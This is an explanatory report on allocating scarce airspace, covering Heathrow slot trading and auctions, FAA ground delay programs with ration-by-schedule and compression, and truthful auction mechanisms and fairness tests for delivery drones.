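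These prices are for good times of day. A daily return flight all year uses 28 weekly slots, seven landings and seven take-offs in each of two seasons. At the £812,000 per slot that Johnson cites, they would cost £22.7 million.

Trading weakens the usual argument that free slots encourage waste. An airline that uses a pair of Heathrow slots for a small regional aircraft gives up the millions it could get by selling them, so it has a reason to put them to their best use. But it also has reasons not to sell to a direct rival, and it can instead sell to an airline that flies different routes, or lease the slots for a season and keep the historic rights. Trading may therefore move slots towards bigger aircraft and longer routes without adding much competition.

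### The dispute over auctions

Supporters of auctions argue mainly that they would give newcomers access to good times of day at a known price, and that the payment would go to the public instead of to whichever airline got the slot decades ago. *Egalitarian and Congestion Aware Truthful Airport Slot Allocation Mechanism* (2021) reports criticisms that historic rights keep newcomers out, encourage established airlines to schedule too many flights so as not to lose slots, and reward hoarding. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, has argued for market-based allocation since 2018.

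A newcomer may still lose every auction. Suppose an airline earns £10 million a year on a route it has to itself, and would earn only £4 million if a rival won a slot and started flying there. The rival would earn £3 million. The incumbent would pay up to £6 million a year to keep the rival out, and the rival could pay at most £3 million, so the incumbent would win the slot even though passengers would gain from competition. The risk is serious at Heathrow, where British Airways and its sister airlines hold about half the slots. Regulators can limit how many slots one airline may hold or reserve some for newcomers, as in the American sale of 2011. Such limits reduce the proceeds and can hurt passengers who benefit from a large airline's connections.

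Airlines argue that auctions would also disrupt their networks. At a hub, one morning arrival may feed passengers into ten departures, and losing its slot can make several of those departures unprofitable. IATA (2024) defends historic rights because they give airlines certainty and recognise what they have invested. Airlines that paid tens of millions for a pair of Heathrow slots would have to pay again for something they thought they owned. Package bids protect combinations of slots within one auction, but they cannot guarantee a slot at a foreign airport that still uses historic rights. Auctioning only new slots, or a few per cent of old ones each year on long leases, avoids most of the disruption but postpones most of the benefit.

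Passengers would bear little of the cost of a slot auction at a full airport, because the number of seats is nearly fixed and airlines already charge what those seats will fetch. Suppose a flight with 180 seats costs £50 a seat to run and sells at £80. The airline earns £5,400 per flight because slots are scarce, and that is the most it would bid for the slot. If it could sell the seats at £90, it would already be doing so. The auction moves up to £5,400 from the airline to the seller and leaves the fare unchanged, much as a toll on Pigou's narrow road would take away the drivers' gain.

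The argument assumes that airlines charge all they can. IAG, which owns British Airways, told Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, in May 2026 that slots can be valuable without airlines earning excess returns. An airline that bought its slots at the market price has already paid for the scarcity. Passengers on little-used regional routes could also lose out, because airlines might drop those flights once each had to cover the price of its slot.

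### Rules and reform proposals in 2026

The global rules are changing slowly. From summer 2027, according to IATA's *Annex. 12.1 Amendments to WASG edition 3*, an airline will need a series of seven slots instead of five to earn historic rights in a summer season. The winter minimum stays at five. ACL will apply the change in Australia, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, but EU and UK law set the minimum at five. ACI wants further changes because, it argues, the 80 per cent test cannot show whether an airline is using scarce capacity well. It proposes regular reviews, after which badly used slots would return to the pool. It does not ask for auctions, but it wants airlines to disclose trades that involve money and to put part of the proceeds into airport capacity.

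The EU still applies the 80/20 rule and the half share for newcomers. In 2011 the European Commission proposed making slot trading explicitly legal everywhere and raising the threshold to 85 per cent, but member states and the European Parliament never agreed on a final text. In August 2025 the Commission opened a new consultation on whether the slot rules still work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU wants feedback on airport-service rules* (2025). The campaign group T&E responded by asking for environmental criteria in the allocation (*EU Airport Legislation needs to be revised*, 2025).

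The UK has the most detailed plans for auctions. In 2023 the Department for Transport suggested auctioning new slots, reserving some for particular purposes, setting an end date on historic rights, limiting leases and creating a public register of trades. It had commissioned the consultancy CEPA to design reform options for an expanded Heathrow, and CEPA studied the failed New York plan. The government has not adopted the proposals. Its temporary power to amend the slot rules, which it used for the 2026 relief, expired on 23 June, and it is seeking a permanent one. The RPC judged the plan for a permanent power fit for purpose but asked ministers to explain how it would work alongside possible auctions and how they would avoid protecting established airlines.

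The decision matters most for Heathrow's proposed third runway, which would raise the airport's limit from 480,000 flights a year to 756,000. At £812,000 for each weekly slot in each season, the extra flights would be worth about £8.6 billion. The real value would be lower, because the added supply would reduce slot prices. Under the present rules the coordinator would allocate the new slots for free, half to newcomers and half to other airlines.

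In the United States, the FAA still limits flights at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Reagan National. Airlines keep their slots if they use them at least 80 per cent of the time, and they may sell or lease them. When slots become available, federal rules provide for a lottery in which airlines take turns choosing. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* proposes package auctions for small reallocations like the one in 2011, which need no change to the regulations. After the New York case, a federal auction of slots that airlines already hold would probably need a new law.

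## Landing times on a bad-weather day

Seasonal slots fix the timetable months ahead, on the assumption that the airport will have its usual capacity. When fog or a thunderstorm cuts that capacity, airlines have only hours to share the loss. In the United States, the FAA handles this with a ground delay program, holding aircraft at their departure airports and assigning each one a landing time. In the late 1990s the agency changed how it assigns those times because the old rule penalised airlines that reported truthfully on their flights.

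### Holding flights on the ground

According to *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013), before 1981 aircraft took off regardless of bad weather at their destination, then circled nearby until they could land, or diverted when fuel ran low. Waiting on the ground is cheaper and safer.

The FAA's Command Center starts by comparing the arrivals it expects in each hour with the number the airport can accept. *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide from the American business-aviation association NBAA, shows an hour at Newark with 47 expected arrivals and room for 32. If all 47 came, 15 would still be in the air at the end of the hour, and the last would wait another 28 minutes. The Command Center's software instead spreads the flights over later hours and gives each a landing time. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* explains that the software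 then subtracts the expected flying time to get a take-off time. A 90-minute flight with a landing time of 12:10 leaves at 10:40. The crew may leave up to five minutes early or late. If they miss that window, they need a new time, which may be much later.

The FAA calls these landing times arrival slots, but they last only for the day and are separate from the slots that airlines keep from year to year. When a problem appears without warning, the agency can order a ground stop, which keeps all flights to an airport on the ground. Silverman (2026), in *Sean Duffy reveals what’s driving Thanksgiving flight delays*, reports that the agency did this for Chicago O'Hare in Thanksgiving week 2026, when surveillance equipment failed, and later switched to a ground delay program.

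### Why airlines hid delays and cancellations

The old rule, known as Grover Jack, assigned landing times in the order of each flight's latest estimated arrival. Those estimates depended partly on what the airlines reported.

Suppose airlines A and B have six flights due five minutes apart, and a storm limits the runway to one landing every ten minutes. If nobody reports a problem, the estimates match the schedule and the flights land in their original order.

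| Flight | Scheduled landing | Landing time in the storm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 0 min |
| A2 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 5 min |
| B1 | 12:10 | 12:20 | 10 min |
| B2 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 15 min |
| A3 | 12:20 | 12:40 | 20 min |
| B3 | 12:25 | 12:50 | 25 min |

If a mechanical fault makes A2 12 minutes late and A reports this before the FAA runs the program, A2's estimate becomes 12:17 and it drops behind B1 and B2. It lands at 12:30, 25 minutes late, although the fault accounts for only 12 of those minutes. The FAA called this the "Double Penalty".

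An airline could also gain by hiding a cancellation. Suppose B decides to cancel B1. If B reports it in advance, every later flight moves up one place, so B2 lands at 12:20 and B3 at 12:40. If B keeps quiet, the FAA reserves 12:20 for a flight that will never arrive. Airlines could already swap their own flights, so B moves B2 to 12:20 and B3 to 12:30. B3 then lands ten minutes earlier than if B had reported the cancellation, and A3 lands ten minutes later. The FAA also keeps 12:50 reserved for B, which no longer needs it, so a seventh flight might wait unnecessarily.

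In a 1996 memo quoted by Schummer and Vohra, Department of Transportation officials asked whether the system could detect an airline that "sits on a slot" it did not plan to use. They also raised the possibility that airlines would invent flights to hold places in the queue.

### Ration, substitute, compress

The FAA and the airlines developed a new system called collaborative decision making, which grew out of data-sharing experiments in 1993. According to *Improving System Performance Through Collaborative Decision Making (CDM)* (Ball, 2001), prototypes started at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, and the system reached all US airports that September. Airlines now send the Command Center their delays and cancellations as they happen, and they see the same demand data as the FAA's specialists.

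Ball, Hoffman and Vossen (2002), in *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, describe the procedure:

1. **Ration by schedule.** The FAA lists flights by their original scheduled arrival and gives each the first free landing time it could meet on that schedule. Reporting a delay or cancellation no longer changes a flight's place.
2. **Substitute and cancel.** The landing times belong to the airline, which may cancel flights and move its others into the gaps.
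3. **Compress.** The FAA fills the remaining gaps. It offers an empty landing time first to the owner's other flights, then to the earliest flight from any other airline that can use it. If another airline's flight takes it, the owner gets the time that flight gave up. The FAA then tries to fill that one in the same way.

These rules remove both penalties. A2 can no longer use 12:10 because of its 12-minute fault, but that landing time still belongs to A. Compression moves B1 into it and gives A2 B1's old time of 12:20. A2 lands 15 minutes late instead of 25, and B1 lands on schedule. If B cancels B1, it can put B2 at 12:20 and B3 at 12:30 whether or not it reports the cancellation, so reporting it does B no harm and frees 12:50 for another airline.

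An airline can also gain by reporting a cancellation. Suppose all six flights have their storm landing times and A then cancels A2. A's only later flight, A3, cannot arrive before 12:20, so A cannot use the 12:10 landing time. If A reports the cancellation, compression moves B1 to 12:10 and gives A the 12:20 landing time. A3 moves from 12:40 to 12:20, B3 takes 12:40, and A receives 12:50, which no flight needs.

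| Flight | Landing time if A keeps quiet | Landing time if A reports |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| B1 | 12:20 | 12:10 |
| B2 | 12:30 | 12:30 |
| A3 | 12:40 | 12:20 |
| B3 | 12:50 | 12:40 |

A3 lands 20 minutes earlier because A reported the cancellation, and B's flights save 20 minutes in total. B2 gains nothing and now lands after A3, although it was scheduled to land first, because A receives an earlier landing time in exchange for the one it released.

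Schummer and Vohra proved that under compression, an airline cannot gain by lying about how early its flights can arrive. They also found that an airline can sometimes gain by keeping a landing time it cannot use, for instance by filling it with a dummy flight. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last*, an article about their research, suggests that the airline would be caught and probably punished, so the brief gain would not be worth it. The FAA's software now also looks for landing times at risk of going unused and automatically moves other flights into them. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* proposes solving the problem with rules under which a cancellation never gives any remaining flight a later landing time.

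### Measured effects of the prototypes

The main early evidence comes from *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000). Four of the five researchers worked for the FAA or for Metron, a consultancy that took part in the reform.

They first measured how early the FAA learned of each flight cancelled between January 1998 and May 1999, using the old data alone and then adding the airlines' new messages. On average, the old data showed a cancellation 29 minutes after the flight's scheduled departure, and the combined data showed it 48 minutes before, a gain of 77 minutes. This assumes that the old system would have treated a missing flight as cancelled as soon as its departure time passed. Under the more realistic assumption that it waited two hours, the gain was 93 minutes. Both figures come from one of the two prototype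 airports, and the results at the other were similar. An hour and a half is a long time for a program that managers plan only a few hours ahead. The comparison shows that the new messages were useful, but it cannot separate the effect of better incentives from that of giving airlines an easy way to send them.

Forecasts of departure times improved less. On days with a ground delay program, the average error in the six hours before departure fell from 28.8 to 26.0 minutes for flights to San Francisco between January 1998 and June 1999, and from 25.5 to 22.3 for flights to Newark. The improvement began before the prototypes, though airlines had already been sending some data for several months.

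Compression had the largest measured effect. Between January 1998 and July 1999 the FAA ran it 1,385 times, in 539 programs at 21 airports. It cut planned delay by an average of 12.7 per cent. Among the airports that used it regularly, the reduction ranged from 7.5 per cent at Atlanta to 18.2 per cent at Boston. In total, it cut planned delay by 3.17 million minutes, or nearly 5,900 per program. Airlines could have achieved about half of that by rearranging their own flights, as they did before the reform. The other half, worth about $40 million at $25 a minute, required exchanges between airlines.

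These are savings in the delay that the FAA assigned, and actual delay may have fallen by less. If flights that left earlier then had to circle, part of the saving was lost, and Ball and colleagues had not yet measured this. At San Francisco, arrivals matched the planned flow only slightly better than before, and the difference was probably not statistically significant.

### Who bears the delay

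In the storm example, the six flights are delayed by a total of 75 minutes. The total is the sum of the landing times minus the sum of the scheduled times, so changing the order of flights within the same six landing times affects only how the delay is divided. Ball and colleagues proved in 2002 that ration-by-schedule makes the longest delay as short as possible, gives that delay to as few flights as possible, then does the same for the next longest delay, and so on. By this measure, it is the fairest way to treat individual flights.

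It can still delay some airlines more than others. In the example, A's three flights lose 25 minutes and B's lose 50, because B's flights come later in the queue. The FAA also has to exempt some flights, such as those already in the air, and it often exempts flights from distant airports, which must leave before anyone knows how bad the weather will be. The remaining flights are then delayed more, and an airline that mostly flies short routes gets more than its share of the delay. Ball and colleagues suggest correcting for this by balancing delay among airlines instead of among flights.

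Operators who file their flight plans late also do badly. A program reserves some landing times for them, but it first assigns each late flight the average delay and then gives it the next reserved time after that. This stops operators from jumping the queue by filing late. It can also mean very long waits for private jets, whose owners often decide to fly at short notice, and the NBAA advises its members to file before a program begins.

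A minute of delay also costs much more on some flights than on others. Ball and colleagues describe a model that a central planner could use to minimise the total cost of delay, but the FAA would need to know about every connecting passenger, crew and aircraft. Ball and colleagues argue that the airlines, which already have this information, should decide which of their own flights to delay. This suits an airline with 40 flights in the program, but an airline with one flight has nothing to rearrange.

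### Proposals for trading landing times

Compression trades landing times between airlines, but the airlines cannot choose their trading partners. Schummer and Vohra show how this can hurt them in an example with five landing times, numbered 1 to 5. Airline A owns time 1, which is empty. Its only flight is at time 5 and cannot land before 2. Airline B owns time 2, also empty, and has a flight at time 4 that could land at 1. Airline C has a flight at time 3 that could also land at 1. Compression moves C's flight to 1, B's to 2 and A's to 3. If A and B traded only with each other, both would do better, with B's flight landing at 1 and A's at 2. Schummer and Vohra designed an alternative, TradeCycle, under which no group of airlines could do better by trading only among themselves.

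Airlines may also want to delay one flight so that another can land earlier. *Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* proposes that they submit "at-least, at-most" offers. In the storm example, A could offer to delay A2 to 12:20 at the latest if A3 moves up to 12:30 or earlier. B could offer to delay B2 to 12:40 if B1 moves up to 12:10. The FAA would match the two offers, and each airline would get an earlier landing time for the flight it cares about most. Airlines can already request trades with one another, but Schummer and Vohra describe that process as unwieldy.

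Airlines have avoided trading landing times for money. Schummer and Vohra list several reasons, including the risks that small flights to small towns would lose out, that airlines would hold on to landing times to speculate, and that bids would reveal how much a flight is worth to the airline.

Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, propose artificial credits instead. If capacity falls by a quarter, an airline with four landings in an hour has a claim to three. If it takes only two, it receives credits equal to that hour's price, and if it takes all four, it pays that price. The price rises until demand fits the remaining capacity. An airline can give up a landing time for a half-empty morning flight and spend the credits on landing a full flight later. Kim and colleagues prove that no such scheme can always be efficient, give airlines no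 reason to misreport what they want, ensure that no airline loses by taking part, and let airlines that don't trade keep their share of the credits. They keep the last two guarantees and accept that an airline may sometimes gain by misreporting.

A simulation compared the market with ration-by-schedule followed by compression, using San Francisco's 591 scheduled arrivals on 20 August 2026. When capacity fell from 52 to 39 landings an hour for four hours, the market cut the cost of delay by 41 to 64 per cent, depending on how the initial credits were shared out. With no landings for two hours and half the normal rate for five more, it cut total costs by 7 to 18 per cent.

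The 18 per cent figure came from giving every airline the same number of credits, which led to 51 cancellations instead of 30. Kim and colleagues valued a cancellation only at the refund, $305 per passenger. If the true cost, including rebooking and stranded crews, were above roughly $720, this version would be worse than the present system. Sharing out credits by number of seats or by each airline's likely delay costs saved less, 11 or 12 per cent, but stranded fewer passengers than the present system, so those savings do not depend on the price of a cancellation. Airlines probably already have some of the simulated gain, because they protect their most important flights by swapping within their own landing times, whereas the comparison system ignores costs.

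### The United States and Europe in 2026

The FAA still rations landing times by schedule and closes the gaps through compression, which now runs continuously in the background. From Tuesday to Friday of Thanksgiving week 2026, weather caused 45 per cent of US flight delays and heavy traffic 35 per cent, according to preliminary government figures that Silverman reports. Better rationing can do little about heavy traffic. In April the FAA ordered airlines to cut 300 daily flights at O'Hare until October 2027.

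The FAA is replacing the ageing software behind its programs over five years, according to its *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*. In June 2026 it gave the company Air Space Intelligence an $875 million, 12-year contract for SMART, a system that uses AI to predict where flights will bunch up before they leave. *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS on plan to cut flight* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that SMART's first task is to reschedule flights that airlines have cancelled because of weather. The FAA launched an AI tool for controllers at the three Washington-area airports in September, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Deploys AI System to Cut Flight Delays at Washington-Area Airports* (2026). If SMART works as planned, the FAA and the airlines will agree on routes and departure times before a shortage develops. The Command Center still relies on ground delay programs when capacity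 drops.

In Europe, local traffic managers watch for overloads at airports and in the airspace between them, and propose limits to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Once Eurocontrol approves a limit, its Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA) software lists the available times at the bottleneck and gives each affected flight a take-off time. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025) describes the rule as first planned, first served, so a flight's place depends on its flight plan, whereas in the United States it depends on the published schedule. A flight may cross several regulated areas, and managers often revise the limits as the weather changes, so the day is harder for airlines to predict.

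## Drones in shared airspace

Delivery drones fly low over towns from many small sites, and sometimes several companies fly above the same streets. The companies' own software keeps the drones apart by checking each planned flight against the others before take-off. The company that files first normally keeps the airspace, whatever the other drone is carrying. The FAA does not assign the drones landing times, as it does for airliners in a storm. Researchers have designed auctions that would favour the flight with the most to lose from waiting, and have tested them in simulation.

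### How operators file a flight

The common technical standard is F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), from ASTM, an international standards body. In UTM, private service providers do for drones some of what air traffic controllers do for airliners.

An operator describes a flight as one or more volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start time and an end time. Together they form the flight's operational intent. Two intents conflict if a volume of one touches a volume of the other and their times overlap, whether or not the drones would come close to each other. For example, if one drone reserves a long block from 12:00 to 12:04, another that would cross the far end at 12:03 conflicts with it, even if the first will have passed that end by 12:02.

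FAA slides and the standard describe roughly this procedure:

1. The operator chooses an area and a time and submits an intent to its provider.
2. The provider asks a shared directory which other providers have flights nearby. The directory holds little more than each flight's approximate location and its provider's contact details.
3. The provider fetches the details from those other providers and checks for conflicts.
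4. If it finds none that the regulator forbids, it marks the intent as accepted. Otherwise the operator changes the route or the time and tries again.
5. The operator activates the intent and flies. If the drone strays outside its volumes, its provider alerts the other providers concerned.

Step 4 results in first come, first served, because an accepted flight stays where it is and the later one has to move. ASTM leaves it to regulators to set priority classes and to decide whether flights of equal priority may overlap. It sets no fairness requirements, but it does require logging of data that could inform future ones. A planned update, *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, is due to cover priority, pre-emption, negotiation and fairness.

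ASTM estimates that these checks make mid-air collisions between drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The reduction depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray. The standard does not cover last-second avoidance or drones outside the system.

### American and European rules in 2026

In the United States, companies still need individual FAA approval to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The agency proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the law requires a final version by 7 December 2026, but on 3 December the rule was still under a White House review that had begun on 10 July.

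The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that operators would rely on automated data service providers to keep drones apart. The FAA would approve the providers, and an operator could act as its own provider. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that providers would need certification under a new Part 146. The agency would therefore supervise the providers but not decide who flies when.

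The proposal would also change who gives way between drones and crewed aircraft. Drones would yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. According to Ryan, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not when it is using an airport, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. In January the FAA reopened public comment, mainly on these provisions. Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

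EU Regulation 2021/664, adopted in 2021, applies in areas that member states designate as "U-space". Police, rescue and medical flights take precedence, and providers handle requests of equal priority in order of arrival. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the regulation as an example of first come, first served in practice. According to ASTM, EU guidance names its standard F3548-21 as one possible way to comply. Adoption of the regulation has been slow, and in July 2025 the trade news site Unmanned Airspace described a "logjam".

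### Shared airspace around Dallas

The busiest published example of drone companies sharing airspace is in the Dallas suburbs. The FAA first authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver there in the same airspace. According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), Wing and a third company, Flytrex, began coordinating automatically in May 2025. In one of the two areas they share, a Wing site lies 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

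In January and February 2026 the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in these areas and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. The companies said that the system resolved every overlap between filed flights and that no conflicts occurred, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026).

The companies produced these figures themselves, and a system that refuses overlapping flights should have no conflicts. They did not say how many flights had to wait or take a longer route, which would show how scarce the airspace was. It was probably not very scarce, since 8,000 deliveries average about 260 a day over both areas, or about 26 an hour even if all of them fell within the ten or so hours a day when both companies were flying. The results are good evidence that rival companies' software can exchange plans reliably, but they don't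 show how well first come first served allocates space in a full corridor.

### A late urgent flight

Suppose a corridor between two tower blocks has room for one drone at a time, and a crossing takes four minutes. At 9:00 a restaurant chain reserves six crossings in a row, from 12:00 to 12:24. At 11:55 a clinic needs to send a blood sample across at noon. Every crossing until 12:24 is already reserved, so the clinic must wait until then or send the sample by a longer route.

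First come, first served would delay the clinic's sample by 24 minutes. Letting the sample go first would delay six meals by four minutes each, which is also 24 minutes in total. If a minute of delay is weighted 10 for the sample and 1 for each meal, the weighted delay is 240 under first come, first served and 24 if the sample goes first.

A priority class for medical flights would solve this case. An archived product document from the drone company DroneUp describes a scheme with two priority levels. An operator must justify using the high level to a committee, and a high-priority flight may then override low-priority ones, even those already in the air. The FAA tested priority flights during a field test of the standard that ran from July 2022 to April 2023, according to its *UFT Final Report*.

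With only two priority levels, a hot meal ranks the same as a spare part for a stopped factory, and two urgent flights still go in the order they were filed. More levels would allow finer distinctions but give operators more reason to exaggerate how urgent their flights are. A committee can check an operator's general case for priority, but not each claim that arrives five minutes before take-off.

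First come first served also rewards early filing. If filing is free, the restaurant chain can reserve the whole lunch hour a day ahead, before it has any orders, and cancel what it doesn't need. Airlines lose a series of slots if they use less than 80 per cent of it, but F3548-21 has no such rule. Operators also have reason to reserve more airspace than they need, because a drone that leaves its volumes is in breach and larger volumes make that less likely. If everyone reserves ten minutes for a four-minute crossing, the corridor's capacity falls from 15 drones an hour to six. CNA, a research organisation working for the FAA, has studied priorities and the splitting of flights into smaller volumes, using a simulator and live flights.

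### Paying for the delay one causes

An auction could account for urgency without a committee, but only if operators have no reason to exaggerate. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments remove that reason. Each operator reports what waiting would cost it. The planner picks the plan with the lowest total reported cost and charges each drone the loss that its presence causes the others.

Suppose drones A and B reach opposite ends of a one-lane corridor at the same moment, so one must wait one step. Waiting would cost A 5 and B 2, so B waits. A pays 2, because B would not have had to wait if A had not been flying. B pays nothing, because it does not delay A.

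Neither A nor B can gain by lying about its cost of waiting, which is truly 5 for A and 2 for B. If B claims 6, it goes first but pays 5 for delaying A, and it saves only the 2 that waiting would have cost it. If A claims 1 to avoid the payment, it saves 2 but suffers a wait that costs it 5. If B claims 4, A's payment rises to 4 and B gains nothing, so a spiteful rival could still use the rule to raise a competitor's payment.

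With more drones, the payment of drone *i* is:

payment = (best total welfare of the others if *i* is left out) − (total welfare of the others in the chosen plan)

Friedrich and colleagues define a drone's welfare as the value of its arrival minus a cost for every step it takes. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on what drone *i* reports. After paying, *i* is left with its own welfare plus everyone else's reported welfare in the chosen plan, minus that fixed term. The planner maximises total reported welfare, so *i* does best by reporting its true numbers.

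In this design, an operator reports only two numbers, the value of arriving and the cost of a step. Earlier auctions treated each route as a package of places and times, and bidders had to price many possible packages.

### Why VCG fails with approximate routes

VCG payments are guaranteed to make honesty the best strategy only if the planner finds the best plan, and conflict-based search is too slow to do that when many drones interact. A faster planner that usually finds good plans can make lying profitable under these payments.

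Suppose B now reaches the corridor two steps before A, and a crossing takes three steps. If B goes first, A waits one step at a cost of 5. If A goes first, B waits five steps, until A has arrived and crossed, at a cost of 10. The best plan therefore sends B first. But suppose the planner uses a simpler rule that always gives the drone with the higher reported cost its fastest route.

If both are honest, A goes first and pays 10 for the delay to B. If A claims that a step costs it only 1, the planner sends B first. A waits at a cost of 5 and pays nothing, so the lie saves it 5. The lie also improves the plan in this case, but an operator can only guess when a lie will do that. Once many operators lie based on such guesses, the planner is working with false numbers.

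Friedrich and colleagues restore honest reporting with a condition that Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced, called maximal-in-range. The planner draws up a list of possible plans, the range, without using the reported values and costs, and then always picks the plan on the list with the highest total reported welfare. The list may leave out the best possible plan. But a lie cannot add a plan to the list. It can only make the planner choose a worse one, measured by the total that the liar's own result depends on. The VCG argument therefore applies again, with the list in place of all possible plans.

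In the example, suppose the list contains both orders of crossing. The planner sends B first, and A waits and pays nothing. To go first, A would have to claim more than 10, and it would then pay 10 to save 5. If the list contained only the plan with A first, A would go first regardless of the claims. That would be wasteful, but no drone could gain by lying.

Most fast planners break this condition because they use the reported costs to choose which plans to evaluate next, so an operator that changes its reported cost also changes which plans the planner evaluates.

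### Three mechanisms: PCBS, EPBS and MCPP

Friedrich and colleagues built three mechanisms that differ in how many plans they choose among.

Payment-CBS (PCBS) uses conflict-based search to find the best of all valid plans, then repeats the search once for each drone, leaving that drone out, to calculate its payment. With 50 drones that makes 51 hard searches, although they can run in parallel.

Exhaustive-PBS (EPBS) adapts priority-based search by exploring both priority rankings of the drones in each collision and keeping every collision-free plan it reaches, rather than stopping at the first. Reported costs don't affect this set, because every drone gets its shortest available path, so the set can serve as the range. One search yields both the plan and the payments, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of drones.

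Monte Carlo prioritized planning (MCPP) draws a fixed number of random rankings of all the drones, usually 100 in the tests, without using the reports. For each ranking, it plans the drones in order, then it picks the ranking with the highest total welfare. With 100 rankings, this takes about 100 single-drone searches per drone, and the rankings can be processed in parallel.

EPBS and MCPP also simplify the payments. To calculate drone *i*'s payment, they find the plan on the existing list that is best for the other drones, rather than planning again without *i*. This needs no further searches, but *i*'s path still takes up space in every plan on the list, so *i* may pay for less than the full delay it causes.

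All three mechanisms are strategyproof, and no operator loses by taking part. A drone stays at home if its route would cost more than its arrival is worth. EPBS and MCPP still keep the space it would have used closed to lower-ranked drones, because their truthfulness proof and easily computed payments depend on leaving the plans unchanged.

### Results from the simulations

Friedrich and colleagues tested the mechanisms on four flat maps with up to 3,000 drones, using 100 random problems for each setting and a limit of 60 or 90 minutes per problem. The baseline was "first come first served", which they modelled as a single random ranking without payments.

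PCBS produced the highest welfare but could not solve the larger problems in time, and EPBS could solve only slightly larger ones. MCPP handled far larger problems and still produced higher welfare than the baseline. On versions of two maps with five layers of airspace, it solved every problem within an hour, with up to thousands of drones. Trying more random rankings produced better plans but took longer.

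An auction's gain over the baseline depends on the traffic and on how much urgency varies. On a layered map of Paris, even the optimal mechanism hardly beat a random order, because drones rarely got in each other's way. The gain was larger on the small maps, and the team could make it almost as large as it liked by making urgency vary more between drones. If the airspace around Dallas is as empty as its delivery numbers suggest, an auction there would currently change very little.

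Unlike the real protocol, the simulated baseline's random order also does not favour operators that file early or reserve too much, so the comparison leaves out the main abuse that an auction might prevent.

With 1,810 drones on the small map, MCPP charged most drones little or nothing, which Friedrich and colleagues take as a sign that the drones caused each other little delay. That seems doubtful, because the map has only about 819 free squares, so fewer than half of the drones could be in the air at once. The payment rule could also explain the low charges. A drone pays only if ignoring its welfare would change which of the 100 plans is best, and ignoring one drone among 1,810 would rarely do so.

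For the same reason, a single urgent drone rarely gets a better route from MCPP by reporting a high cost. The clinic's sample would depend largely on where the winning ranking happened to place its drone. For drones that everybody knows to be urgent, Friedrich and colleagues suggest drawing only rankings that place them near the front. This is again a priority class, with an auction among the other flights.

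### Fairness

A plan with the highest total welfare may treat some drones badly. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, name this as a key limitation of the three mechanisms and add three tests of fairness. Suppose there are only two possible plans for two drones:

| Plan | Welfare of drone 1 | Welfare of drone 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 11 |
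| Q | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The mechanisms above would choose P. Under ε-envy-freeness, no two drones' welfare may differ by more than a set amount ε, and only Q meets this condition when ε is 2. Max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off drone as well off as possible, also favours Q.

A plan is proportionally fair if no switch to another plan gives a positive sum of the drones' percentage gains and losses in welfare. Switching from P to Q lowers drone 1's welfare by 50 per cent and raises drone 2's by 300 per cent, so P fails. Switching back raises drone 1's welfare by 100 per cent and lowers drone 2's by 75 per cent, so Q fails too. Anand and colleagues apply the envy test first, then compare the plans that pass only with one another. If ε is 2, only Q passes the envy test, so it also passes the other tests and the planner picks it. If ε is 10, both plans pass the envy test but fail proportional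 fairness, leaving the planner no plan to choose.

Equal welfare is also a questionable goal when flights differ in value. If one drone's arrival is worth 0.9 and another's 0.1, their welfare differs widely even when both fly their ideal routes. With a small ε, the planner would have to delay the valuable flight just to narrow the gap.

Anand and colleagues' faster algorithm, Fair-ICTS, took at most about three seconds on four small and medium maps, while their version of conflict-based search took up to 92 seconds. Both search many complete plans to find the fair ones, so they would scale poorly to the thousands of drones that MCPP can handle.

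They also describe a payment rule and state, without a proof, that it makes reporting true costs each drone's best strategy. The set of fair plans depends on the reported costs, so it is not fixed in advance and the maximal-in-range argument does not apply. The payment rule also looks wrong. A drone pays the lowest claim that would have won its route, multiplied by the number of steps in the route. In the first corridor example, A needs to claim just over 2 to go first. If A's route is ten steps long, it pays 20 to avoid a wait that costs it 5. Unless the waiting drone must also pay, A would do better to understate its cost and let B through.

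### Assumptions behind the auction designs

Friedrich and colleagues assume that drones report their start and destination truthfully, since a route to the wrong place is worthless. But a route to a false destination may pass over the real one. An operator could also file flights for drones that will never take off. Either lie would change the list of plans, which must not depend on anything operators can falsify. Regulators could catch much of this by comparing filed flights with actual ones.

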